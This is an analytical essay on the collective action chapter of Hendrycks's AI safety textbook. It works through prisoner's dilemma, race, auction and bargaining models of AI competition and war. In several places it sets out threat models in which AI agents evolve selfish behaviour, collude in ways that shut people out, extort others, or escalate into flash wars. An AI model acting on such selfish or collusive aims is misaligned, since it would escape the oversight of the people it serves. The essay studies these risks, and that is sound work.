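# Collective action problems and evolutionary pressure in AI safety teaching

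## The textbook chapter and the concepts it uses

A collective action problem is a situation in which each agent does best by not contributing, yet all are worse off when none contributes than when all do. In overfishing, for example, each crew earns more by catching more fish, whatever the other crews do, but when every crew does this, the stock collapses and they all lose their living. Climate change and arms races are often explained the same way. The idea is now also used in teaching AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

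Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* covers collective action problems in the seventh of its eight chapters, on pages 362 to 445. The publisher lists 84 pages for this chapter, more than for any other. The chapter on making a single AI system safe has 61, and the one on governance has 49. Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and created MMLU, a widely used test of language models. The book is for upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates, assumes no background in AI or philosophy, and is free to read online. Its website cites it as Hendrycks (2024), but the imprint page gives the year as 2025.

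In the 84-page chapter, Hendrycks draws on game theory, the study of war and evolutionary biology to argue that AI could turn out badly for everyone even if each system did what its owner wanted.

### How the chapter came about

Hendrycks had hardly written about the subject three years earlier. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out a research agenda for machine learning (ML), the technique behind modern AI, in four areas. Robustness meant building systems that withstand attacks and freak events. Monitoring meant spotting misuse and hidden faults, and alignment meant giving systems objectives that match human values. The fourth area, systemic safety, concerned the social and technical setting around an AI system.

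Under that last heading, Hendrycks and colleagues developed two examples, using ML to defend computer networks and using it to help institutions forecast events and make decisions. They mentioned cooperation in one clause, as a research area that might emerge. They discussed competition mainly in the introduction, as a reason not to leave safety to the market. Their example was Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people.

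The Introduction to ML Safety course added game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to the teaching material. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022), a post published under forum usernames, presented the course as free online material for students who already knew machine learning. The course's unit on systemic safety added a third topic, cooperation among AI systems, and the lecture on it taught several concepts that the textbook later used.

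The evolutionary material comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argues that competition will act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on organisms, and will favour selfish ones. The course had a lecture with the same title, and its slides already contain the point on which the textbook chapter is based, that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. The slides illustrate this with a model of housing in which residents stay if more than a third of their neighbours belong to their own group, and otherwise move. Although this preference is mild, the moves add up to a highly segregated town.

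In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) named four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI systems that escape human control. In an AI race, companies or states develop or deploy AI faster, and with less care, than they would if rivals held back. They combined the game-theoretic argument about races with a section on evolution that draws heavily on the natural selection paper. They think that if an existential catastrophe happens, meaning one from which humanity could not recover, the most likely reason will be that the rivals never agreed to stop racing. This view, if accepted, is a reason to give races a long chapter.

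The textbook opens with a version of that overview and discusses the AI race at length in the collective action chapter. Systemic safety still has a heading, but it gets only about two pages (169 to 171) in the chapter on single systems, where it means using AI to defend against hackers, pandemics and misinformation. The collective action chapter has 84 pages. Comparing the two slightly understates the book's coverage of the setting around AI, since the chapters on safety engineering, complex systems and governance also deal with it. Still, cooperation and competitive pressure, which got a clause and a paragraph in 2021, now fill the longest chapter in the book.

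Hendrycks wrote or co-wrote the paper, the lecture, the overview and the textbook, and they share some examples. Both the overview and the chapter, for instance, describe OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a "capped-profit" company. Because the four works share an author, finding the evolutionary argument in all of them is not independent evidence that it is well established.

### Steering each agent and steering the system

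Hendrycks puts the chapter's thesis as an inequality: "Steering each agent ≠ steering the system." An agent here is anything that makes choices, whether a person, a company, a state or an AI system. He argues that loyal AI agents and well-meaning operators are not enough, because their interactions can produce results that none of them chose.

His best example is the Rockefeller forest of Northern California, where the trees average more than 350 feet. A tall trunk takes resources to grow and may break. In Hendrycks's model, height benefits a tree only by raising it above its neighbours, where it gets more light. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get as much light as before, with far fewer resources and less risk of breaking. But a single tree that stopped at 150 feet would end up in the shade, and trees cannot agree to limit their height. Hendrycks reasons the same way about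 long working hours and military budgets. People give up free time, and states give up money for schools, to gain on rivals who are doing the same, so nobody's relative position changes.

In the traffic jam, another of his opening examples, no driver would gain by staying put, and drivers could clear the jam if they had a signal to all pull away at once. In the forest, each tree gains by growing taller than the others. Hendrycks claims a common structure only for "most" of his examples, so he may well have seen this difference, but it matters for the strongest version of his thesis, which is that things can go wrong even when all agents, human and AI, share the same goals. The forest doesn't support that version, because each tree needs light for itself, so the trees have matching goals but not a common one. We can use arithmetic on the game the chapter builds on to check whether agents with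 a truly common goal can still fail.

Hendrycks divides the dangers, "crudely" by his own account, into multi-human and multi-AI dynamics. Multi-human dynamics mainly involve companies and states. He fears that competition will push them to hand AI systems more and more power, until people become a "second-class species". Warning them may not help much, because a state may accept a high risk of disaster if it expects that staying out of the race would mean losing a war. Multi-AI dynamics arise among AI agents that act with less and less human oversight. Such agents might evolve selfish behaviour, cooperate in ways that shut people out, or make threats and fight on an extreme scale. The evidence on multi-human dynamics is much stronger, because companies and states have left decades of records, while the claims about AI agents were largely forecasts when Hendrycks wrote them.

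The rest of the chapter has four main parts:

- Game theory, the longest at 34 pages, explains how rational agents reach results they all dislike, in a single meeting of two players, over repeated meetings, and in large groups.
- Cooperation goes through five mechanisms that lead animals and people to help one another, from returned favours to institutions, and considers how each might misfire among AI agents.
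- Conflict uses bargaining theory, which deals with how parties reach or fail to reach a settlement, to explain why agents who know that fighting is costly may fight anyway.
- Evolutionary pressures makes the case that natural selection operates on AI systems and tends to favour selfish ones.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists model a situation as a set of players, choices and payoffs, where payoffs are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. They usually assume that players are self-interested and rational, so each tries to get their own highest payoff. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

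In Hendrycks's telling, the police have caught two would-be thieves, Alice and Bob, breaking into a house. They can prove trespassing but not burglary. They hold the two in separate cells and offer each the same deal in return for a confession that the pair meant to commit burglary. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. A payoff matrix is a table with one cell for each combination of choices. This one gives the years in jail:

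| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 8, Bob 0 |
| **Alice confesses** | Alice 0, Bob 8 | Alice 3, Bob 3 |

If both stay silent, the police have only the trespassing charge and each suspect serves one year. If only Bob confesses, his testimony convicts Alice of burglary, so she serves eight years and he goes free. If only Alice confesses, she goes free and Bob serves eight years. If both confess, each serves three years.

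Alice does not know what Bob will do, so she considers each of his choices. If Bob stays silent, confessing gets her 0 years instead of 1. If Bob confesses, confessing gets her 3 years instead of 8. Confessing is therefore her dominant strategy, a choice that is better for her whatever the other player does. Bob faces the same options and sentences, so they both confess and serve three years.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If Alice alone switched to silence, she would serve eight years instead of three. The outcome is also Pareto inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make someone better off and no one worse off. If both stayed silent, each would serve two fewer years.

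Pareto efficiency is a weak standard, though. The cell in which Alice serves eight years while Bob walks free is Pareto efficient, because no other cell shortens her sentence without lengthening his. The standard also covers only the players, leaving out others such as the police, who presumably prefer two confessions. Hendrycks finds the same structure in a price war between two shopkeepers, and he notes that he is leaving out their customers, who get cheaper goods. Whether a prisoner's dilemma among companies is bad for the public therefore depends on whom it harms.

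In the general form, let *a* be each player's payoff when both cooperate and *d* when both defect. Let *c* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and *b* the payoff for cooperating against a defector. Defection is dominant when *c* > *a* and *d* > *b*. A true dilemma also requires *a* > *d*, since otherwise mutual defection would be no worse for the players than mutual cooperation. If jail years count as negative payoffs, the payoffs in the story are 0 > −1 > −3 > −8, which matches *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*.

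Changing the payoffs can remove the dilemma. Hendrycks supposes that a criminal gang punishes anyone who confesses, and that the punishment is as bad as three more years in jail. If Bob stays silent, confessing now gives Alice the equivalent of 3 years instead of 0, so she does better to stay silent too, and mutual silence becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual confession, equivalent to 6 years each, remains an equilibrium because a player who switched to silence alone would get 8. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Staying silent is Alice's better choice only if she thinks Bob is more likely than not to stay silent.

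One can also change what the players want. Suppose Alice and Bob each care about the other's sentence as much as their own, so both want to minimize the total. Hendrycks writes that such players would converge on cooperation, since mutual silence has the lowest total, two years. This doesn't quite follow, because mutual confession is still a Nash equilibrium. If Bob confesses, the total is eight years if Alice stays silent and six if she confesses, so she should confess too.

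The bad outcome is fragile, because Alice should choose silence as soon as she thinks the chance that Bob will stay silent is above one in four. But this calculation supports the strong version of the thesis better than the forest example does. It shows that agents with a common goal can get stuck in a bad outcome, though they need much less trust to get out of it than rivals would.

### Fitness and selfishness

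The evolutionary part of the chapter depends on the term "fitness", whose everyday sense is misleading. Fitness is how much a variant propagates relative to others, regardless of its strength or quality. Sea sponges are neither quick nor clever, but they have survived and reproduced for hundreds of millions of years. Hendrycks applies the term to AI systems, which propagate when people copy, imitate or widely adopt them. A system may gain fitness by being safe or by merely looking safe.

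In the evolutionary sense, behaviour is selfish if it helps spread one's own information at the expense of others, whether or not this is intended. In an animal the information is mostly genes; in an AI system it could be code or a design that others imitate. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, behaves selfishly without any malice when it takes over an ant's brain and makes the ant climb a stalk of grass, where a sheep eats it and becomes the fluke's next host. By the same definition, an AI system that spreads because it does a clerk's job more cheaply, and leaves the clerk out of work, has behaved selfishly even if nothing in it represents what a clerk is. Because the definition requires much less than greed or malice, a prediction that AI agents will be "selfish" is easier to fulfil than it sounds.

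## The case that competition leads rational actors to outcomes none of them wants

Unlike Alice and Bob, who faced their choice only once, companies and states deal with the same rivals for years. Hendrycks argues that this doesn't make cooperation easy, even though each can respond to what the other did last time. His models of AI races start from the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then add bigger prizes, more rivals and faster weapons.

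### Playing the dilemma more than once

If Bob confesses in one round, Alice can punish him by confessing in the next. But suppose both know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish a confession in round ten, so both confess then. Since nothing they do in round nine will change that, they have no reason to stay silent in round nine either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so they confess in all ten.

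The result changes when the players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose two players both follow the "grudger" strategy, which means staying silent until the other confesses and then confessing in every later round. With the jail sentences from the earlier example, a player who confesses first serves 0 years instead of 1 in that round, but 3 instead of 1 in every round after it. If another round follows with probability δ, a player who stays silent serves 1/(1 − δ) years on average and one who confesses serves 3δ/(1 − δ), so silence is better when δ is above one third. But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two players who always confess are also in equilibrium, however likely they are to meet again.

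The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which strategies for this game played one another. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, often won. It never outscored a partner, but the prize went to the best total over all matches. Over six rounds of the jail game against someone who always confesses, a tit-for-tat player serves 23 years and the partner 15. But two tit-for-tat players serve only 6 years each, while two constant confessors serve 18 each. With these jail terms, tit-for-tat beats constant confession only if more than about 36% of opponents also play tit-for-tat and the rest always confess.

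Hendrycks sees the release of AI chatbots as a game of this kind. Some companies held theirs back over safety worries, others released first and gained attention and investment, and the cautious ones then hurried to release theirs. In his terms, the early releasers defected and the rest followed. The comparison is imperfect because the late companies were presumably trying to catch up, not to punish anyone.

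Repeated play also allows extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can mostly return cooperation for cooperation but defect now and then, at a rate that leaves the partner better off tolerating it. Hendrycks's example is a strategy called Extort-2. The usual tournament payoffs are 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Extort-2 cooperates with probability 8/9 after both players cooperated, 1/2 if it alone cooperated, 1/3 if it alone defected, and never after both defected. Against a partner who always cooperates, it defects in a quarter of the rounds and averages 3.5 points per round to the partner's 2.25. Compared with the 1 point for mutual defection, the extortionist gains 2.5 and the partner 1.25. This two-to-one ratio holds however the partner plays, so the partner cannot lower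 the extortionist's score without lowering its own.

Two extortionists who meet soon get stuck at 1 point each, since neither cooperates after a round of mutual defection. Hendrycks accepts that this is why extortion rarely wins tournaments. He still worries about extortion because it does better in small groups, and there may be only a few very powerful AI agents. He also argues that two aims of AI safety work could make agents easier to extort. An agent that weighs harms by their true size would respond more than a person would to a threat against millions, and an impartial agent would care about threats to strangers, perhaps even to simulated minds.

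Hendrycks thinks such extortion may be improbable but would have enormous effects. Extort-2 is weak evidence for it, because a player facing Extort-2 still does better than under mutual defection, while a kidnapper threatens to make the victim much worse off than if they had never met. His better evidence is ransomware and hostage-taking, which work on people who know exactly what is happening to them.

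### Bidding with risk

Hendrycks models races between companies as a war of attrition. Each rival bids the probability of catastrophe it will tolerate. The highest bidder wins the prize if no catastrophe happens, but the losers cannot take back the risks they took. This resembles what economists call an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids. According to Hendrycks, two rivals with the same understanding of the race will push each other up to a loss of one third of the prize's value. If the catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good, each will accept a 33% chance of it. He then supposes that companies value winning almost as much as survival, and concludes that they might accept a 33% chance of existential catastrophe.

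For the one-third figure, Hendrycks cites *Algorithmic Game Theory*, a 2007 textbook by Noam Nisan and others, and Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2022), an overview of how societies might steer AI. Dafoe cites page 236 of the textbook for the result that each of two bidders pays, on average, a third of the prize's average value to a bidder. Neither Hendrycks nor Dafoe derives the figure, but it follows from a standard exercise.

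Suppose each bidder has a private value *v* for the prize, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In equilibrium each bids *v*²/2. To check this, let a bidder with value *v* bid as though her value were *w*. She wins with probability *w* and pays *w*²/2 whether or not she wins, so her expected gain is *vw* − *w*²/2, which is highest when *w* = *v*. The average bid is then 1/6, a third of the average value of 1/2.

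The figure of one third is therefore an average over bidders who don't know each other's values, and individual bids vary around it. A bidder who values the prize at 1 bids half that value, and one who values it at 0.2 bids a tenth of that value. If both value the prize equally and know this, each bids at random between nothing and the full value, and the average bid is half the prize. This case seems closer to the race that Hendrycks describes. Dafoe also mentions a related literature in which two-player contests use up 50% of the prize. The auction differs from a catastrophe in an important way, since a bidder pays only their own bid, while a catastrophe harms both rivals regardless of who caused it.

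The figure is even less reliable for companies. Dafoe was writing about great powers, whose leaders might think that losing a race for decisive technology would be comparable to nuclear war, whereas a company's owners and staff would survive its bankruptcy. If they regard an existential catastrophe as 100 times as bad as winning is good, a loss worth a third of the prize corresponds to a risk of 0.33%, not 33%. Hendrycks would answer that market pressure makes companies act as if they were fighting for survival, but the model assumes this, so it can't be used as evidence for it.

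The qualitative result is more robust than the number. Rational rivals may knowingly accept a substantial, but not unlimited, risk of disaster for a big enough prize. Dafoe expects real races to be worse than the model. Economists joke that the way to raise $100 is to hold an all-pay auction for $10, because inexperienced bidders keep raising their bids to avoid losing the money they have already committed. Leaders may also be overconfident or care about winning for its own sake. And if each side thinks its own project is the safer one, each will see the other as reckless and take more risks in response.

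### Fear, free riding and automation

An arms race can start from fear alone, without the prize that rivals want in an attrition race. In the security dilemma, which John Herz described in 1950, one of two peaceful countries buys weapons to feel safe, the other feels less safe and buys more, and both end up poorer and in more danger. Hendrycks applies the model to the nuclear arms race and then to military AI. Automated weapons react faster than people do, so a country that requires human approval for every shot may lose to one that doesn't, and each has a reason to drop that requirement before the other does.

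Hendrycks likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, but his story fits a stag hunt at least as well. If neither country wants to attack, and each arms only because the other might, then each likes mutual restraint best and would not arm against a rival it knew to be unarmed. These preferences make mutual restraint an equilibrium, as well as mutual arming.

With many players, Hendrycks describes the choice as contributing to a common good or free riding on the contributions of others. Let *b* be your share of the good when everyone else contributes, and *c* your cost of contributing. Your payoffs are:

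| | The others contribute | The others free ride |
|---|---|---|
| **You contribute** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **You free ride** | *b* | 0 |

Free riding is better by *c* in both columns. If everyone therefore free rides, everyone gets 0, although each would have had *b* − *c* if all had contributed.

The matrix leaves out what your own contribution adds to the good. That matters little for one voter among millions, but more for one of a handful of leading AI companies. If each contribution creates a benefit *B* that all *n* players share equally, a contributor puts in *c* and gets *B*/*n* back, so there is a dilemma only if *B*/*n* < *c* < *B*. With *B* = 30 and *c* = 10, each of five companies would get back 6 and would rather free ride. With only two companies, each would get back 15 and would contribute even if the other did not.

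Hendrycks suggests changing the payoffs through social norms, which he calls mutual coercion, or through laws, which he calls external coercion. He argues that leaving the decision to AI representatives would not help by itself, because they would face the same incentives as the people they represent.

He applies the many-player model to two possible disasters. In one, a "flash war", several countries have let AI systems retaliate without human approval. Every system does what its owner wants, which is to defend the country. Then one system mistakes something harmless for an attack and strikes. The target's system strikes back, and the war spreads before anyone can stop it. If ten countries had such systems, each with a 1% annual chance of making this mistake, the chance of at least one mistake each year would be nearly 10%. Keeping a soldier in the loop would help only if the soldier refused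 the machine's instruction to fire. All the countries would be safer without automatic retaliation, but a country that gave it up alone might invite an attack.

The flash war supports Hendrycks's thesis about steering agents better than the Rockefeller forest does, because the systems are loyal and nobody gains from the result. Dafoe points to stock markets, where "flash crashes" have wiped out huge sums within minutes. Militaries cannot undo a missile strike, though, whereas an exchange can halt trading after a crash.

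The other disaster is an "autonomous economy" that people can no longer steer. Companies hand one job after another to AI, eventually even executive decisions, because those that hold back lose to competitors that automate. Hendrycks says all of them would prefer to avoid this outcome. That is less obvious here than in the case of war, since automation also makes goods cheaper and some owners might be content with the result.

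Dafoe argues more generally that competition pushes people to give up things they value, such as safety, privacy or equality, whenever these get in the way of competitive performance. He calls this value erosion. Critics object that two centuries of economic and military competition have left people richer and freer. Dafoe replies that this may be because industrial machines made human labour more productive, and because states came to depend on educated and supportive citizens. AI could reverse the trend if it mostly replaces workers and makes governments less dependent on public support. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will replace human labour or complement it, which game theory cannot settle.

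### A race worked out in numbers

Unlike the models above, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how the danger changes with the number of rivals and with what they know about each other. It models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

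When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/*μ*. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

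Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

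Adding teams or enmity raises the risk in every column. More surprisingly, information can raise it too. Two moderately hostile teams take no risks when neither knows how strong either team is, but learning their own strength raises the risk of disaster to 56%, because a team that finds out it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning. When all the teams know each other's strength, the leader takes risks only if the runner-up is close behind.

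A larger *μ* makes skill matter more relative to shortcuts, so the risk falls. A larger *μ* can also reverse the effect of adding teams. With *μ* = 5, enmity of 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*, and the teams in the model cannot stay out of the race or agree to slow it. The result about information also depends on how decisive the race is. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. In less decisive races, openness is better overall, because rivals who discover a wide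 gap between them compete less.

Other researchers drop the assumption that teams work out an equilibrium. In evolutionary game theory, which the CAIS textbook covers in an appendix, strategies that do well spread through a population. Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues used this method in *To regulate or not* (2019) and found that when teams can reach AI supremacy soon, those that ignore safety win the race, which harms society. They also found that regulation helps only under certain conditions.

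Suppose, as a simplification, that careless teams work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and always beat them, but lose everything in an accident with probability *p*. If *p* is below 33%, two careless teams do better on average than two careful ones, so a rule requiring care would leave both worse off. If *p* is above 78%, careful teams do better even when half of their rivals are careless, so care can spread without a rule. Regulation is most useful between those values, where carelessness tends to win although everyone would do better if all teams were careful. This assumes that an accident hurts only the careless team. If it also hurts outsiders, a rule may be worth having at much lower risks.

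### Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. This is doubtful when defecting means building a technology that might destroy whoever builds it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that developers are going fast but denies that this makes it an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good for them even if they are selfish. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue similarly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Advocates of an American race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, since it could start a war between great powers, lead to a loss of control over the AI, or undermine liberal democracy. They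 call the situation a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two people who hold the opposing view. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be very unstable, because either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence first, and a side that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is a bad guide to superintelligence because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the safety advocates' own view, building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that kept its promise not to build it could not retaliate against one that cheated. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were well above 50%.

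The essay's author, who teaches philosophy, tested this with a simple model. Two sides each choose to pause or build. If both pause, nothing changes. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and whoever is first either controls the AI or loses control of it and brings disaster on everyone. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9. One matrix can then show your payoffs for two beliefs about the chance of losing control, 5% and 20%:

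| | Your rival pauses | Your rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 0 at either risk | −1.4 at 5%; −2.6 at 20% |
| **You build** | +0.5 at 5%; −1.0 at 20% | −0.45 at 5%; −1.8 at 20% |

If you believe the risk is 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, although both sides would prefer a mutual pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If you believe the risk is 20%, building against a rival who pauses gives you −1.0, while pausing gives you 0, so you would rather pause too. You still do better to build if the rival builds. The change in belief about risk alone turns the game into a stag hunt.

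The switch comes when the chance of disaster equals *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad disaster is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the threshold as 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's 50% is right only if *W* and *D* are equal. How bad it would be to lose to the other side does not affect the threshold.

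In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a similar result from different assumptions. In their basic model, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks, is certain to arrive, and two countries choose only whether to speed it up. The first to get it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. Acceleration by either country adds risk that lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is smaller. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, accelerating alone gains a country 2 before subtracting *c*,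 so the game becomes a coordination game when the perceived value of *c* exceeds 2.

One good reply from race theorists is that the prize may be larger than the essay supposes. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who would otherwise age and die might hope superintelligence would let them live almost forever. Such a leader could rationally run a much higher risk than the public would want.

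Another reply is that pausing requires trust in your rival, and the fear of losing raises how much trust is needed. In the matrix at 20% risk, pausing is the better choice only if you think your rival is more than 44% likely to pause. At 12% risk, just past the threshold, the figure is 81%. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, the figure at 20% risk would rise from 44% to 71%. Ash's worry can therefore make a pause too risky to choose, though it does not turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating has the same effect, because it lowers how much each side can reasonably trust the other.

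Both sides must also believe in the danger. If one country puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, the less worried country builds whatever the other does, and the more worried one, knowing this, builds too, which starts a race. This seems a more serious problem for the stag hunt argument than the size of the threshold, because, as Dafoe notes, judgements about AI risk may depend heavily on theory, and people tend to see their own projects as the safe ones.

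The race may also be a game of chicken, in which each side wants to race if the other holds back but would rather yield than have both race. Abraham and colleagues consider this unrealistic under their assumptions, including that a single reckless country creates as much risk as two, but they list that assumption as one later work could change. Suppose, with the same numbers, that one country accelerating costs both 1, and two accelerating costs both 4. If both hold back, each gets 6. A country that accelerates alone gets 7 and leaves its rival with 3, but if both accelerate, each gets only 2. These payoffs make the race a game of chicken, so each country gains by convincing the other that it will never slow down. A country may therefore declare the race unstoppable to make its rival yield.

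The essay's model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's AI could cause one too, independently and with the same probability, then above a risk of about 11% pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The model's result therefore depends heavily on whether a second reckless project adds to the danger or only changes who causes it.

Restraint may be easier to sustain when the game is repeated, but AGI could end the game. Abraham and colleagues extended their model to many rounds. In each round, countries earn something from ordinary AI progress, and AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. If countries stick to one strategy throughout, mutual restraint is stable when a country's ordinary returns from restraint exceed those from accelerating alone by a margin that depends on *p*. With the numbers above and a cost *c* of 1, the margin is about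 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 1 if it has a 50% chance. Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI becomes more likely to arrive each round, for much the same reason that Alice and Bob confess when they know which round is the last.

Abraham and colleagues found that in all the games they analysed, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. They therefore emphasise verification, which would let each country see that the other is holding back. In a stag hunt, verification could be enough without penalties because neither country wants to race alone, but in a prisoner's dilemma a country would want to race even if it saw its rival holding back. Dafoe describes a trade-off between transparency and security in inspections. A country has to reveal enough about its AI projects to reassure its rival, but not so much that the rival can use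 the information against it.

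## The case that capable agents may still choose conflict

In the games so far, the players could only cooperate or defect. Real rivals can also negotiate, which makes war harder to explain. Fighting destroys lives and property, so both sides could do better by agreeing in advance to the division they expect from a war and keeping what it would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to find such a deal. Hendrycks applies the theory that grew out of this question, called bargaining theory, to AI systems as well as states.

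### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs them *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ. A can expect 100*p* − *c*ᴬ from war, so it will accept any share larger than that. B can expect 100(1 − *p*) − *c*ᴮ, so it will let A have anything up to 100*p* + *c*ᴮ. The shares between these limits form the bargaining range, the settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ, the combined cost of the war. If A has a 60% chance of winning and war costs each side 10, the range runs from 50 to 70.

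The two sides do not need to be equally strong. If A had only a 10% chance of winning, the range would run from 0 to 20, and A would get a small share without a war.

Hendrycks illustrates the range with a customer who trips in a shop and sues the owner. She has a 60% chance of winning $40,000, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. She can expect $24,000 − $10,000 = $14,000 from a trial, and the owner can expect to lose $24,000 + $10,000 = $34,000. Any settlement between $14,000 and $34,000 is better for both than going to court.

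The calculation treats each side as a single person who bears all the losses from war. A leader who keeps the spoils while others die may want a war that leaves the country worse off. Hendrycks expects automated armies to make such wars easier to start, because politicians will face less anger at home when machines do the fighting. Smaller losses also narrow the range of deals that both sides would accept. If each side's loss from fighting fell from 10 to 2, the range would shrink from 50–70 to 58–62. A deal would still be possible, but a smaller obstacle could prevent it.

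### How rivals miss the deal

One obstacle is a shift in power. Suppose A's chance of winning will soon fall from 60% to 30%, which moves the range to 20–40. B can promise A a permanent share of 60, but once B is stronger it can demand a new division, and A may have to accept as little as 20, whereas fighting now is worth 50 to A. B could make up for this by conceding more in the meantime, but if the shift is large and fast, it may not have enough to offer. A court could hold B to its promise, but Hendrycks assumes that no authority stands above the parties. He cites the Suez Crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked a rising Egypt. He argues that nobody can predict how powerful future AI systems will be, so a state might attack a rival because it expects the rival's AI to bring a decisive advantage.

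A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Hendrycks uses these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B defends | B attacks first |
|---|---|---|
| **A defends** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A attacks first** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so each side would attack even a rival it knew to be peaceful.

The matrix leaves out negotiation, but the territory example shows how large a first-strike advantage must be to rule out a deal. If striking first adds 15 points to the attacker's chance of winning, A can expect 75 − 10 = 65 from attacking and will accept no less. B can expect 55 − 10 = 45, so it will leave A at most 55, and no division satisfies both. With an advantage of only 5 points, A would accept 55 and B would concede up to 65, so a deal is possible. When war costs each side 10, no deal is possible once the advantage exceeds 10 points.

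Hendrycks thinks AI could give countries an advantage in attacking first, either in cyberwarfare or through a sudden leap that a country wants to exploit before its rivals catch up. Negotiation is especially hard in cyberwarfare, because an attacker who proves that it can break into a rival's servers also shows the rival what to repair. He proposes keeping defence stronger than attack.

Some goods also seem impossible to divide. Hendrycks imagines an AI training system that would let its owner dominate the world, but would lose this power if rivals split up its computers. The rivals could toss a weighted coin for it. In the territory example, a toss that gives A a 60% chance of winning everything is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. But the loser has no reason to respect the toss if it can still fight, and a winner who dominates the world could take back any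 compensation it had promised. Indivisible goods therefore cause war mainly because nobody can enforce the promises, as with power shifts.

Rivals may also disagree about who would win. If the customer in the lawsuit thinks her chance is 80% and the owner thinks it is 20%, she will demand at least $22,000 and he will offer at most $18,000. They could compare evidence, but she gains by claiming a strong case whether or not she has one, so he has reason to doubt her. Fearon argued that rational states go to war either because they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because they cannot commit to keeping a deal.

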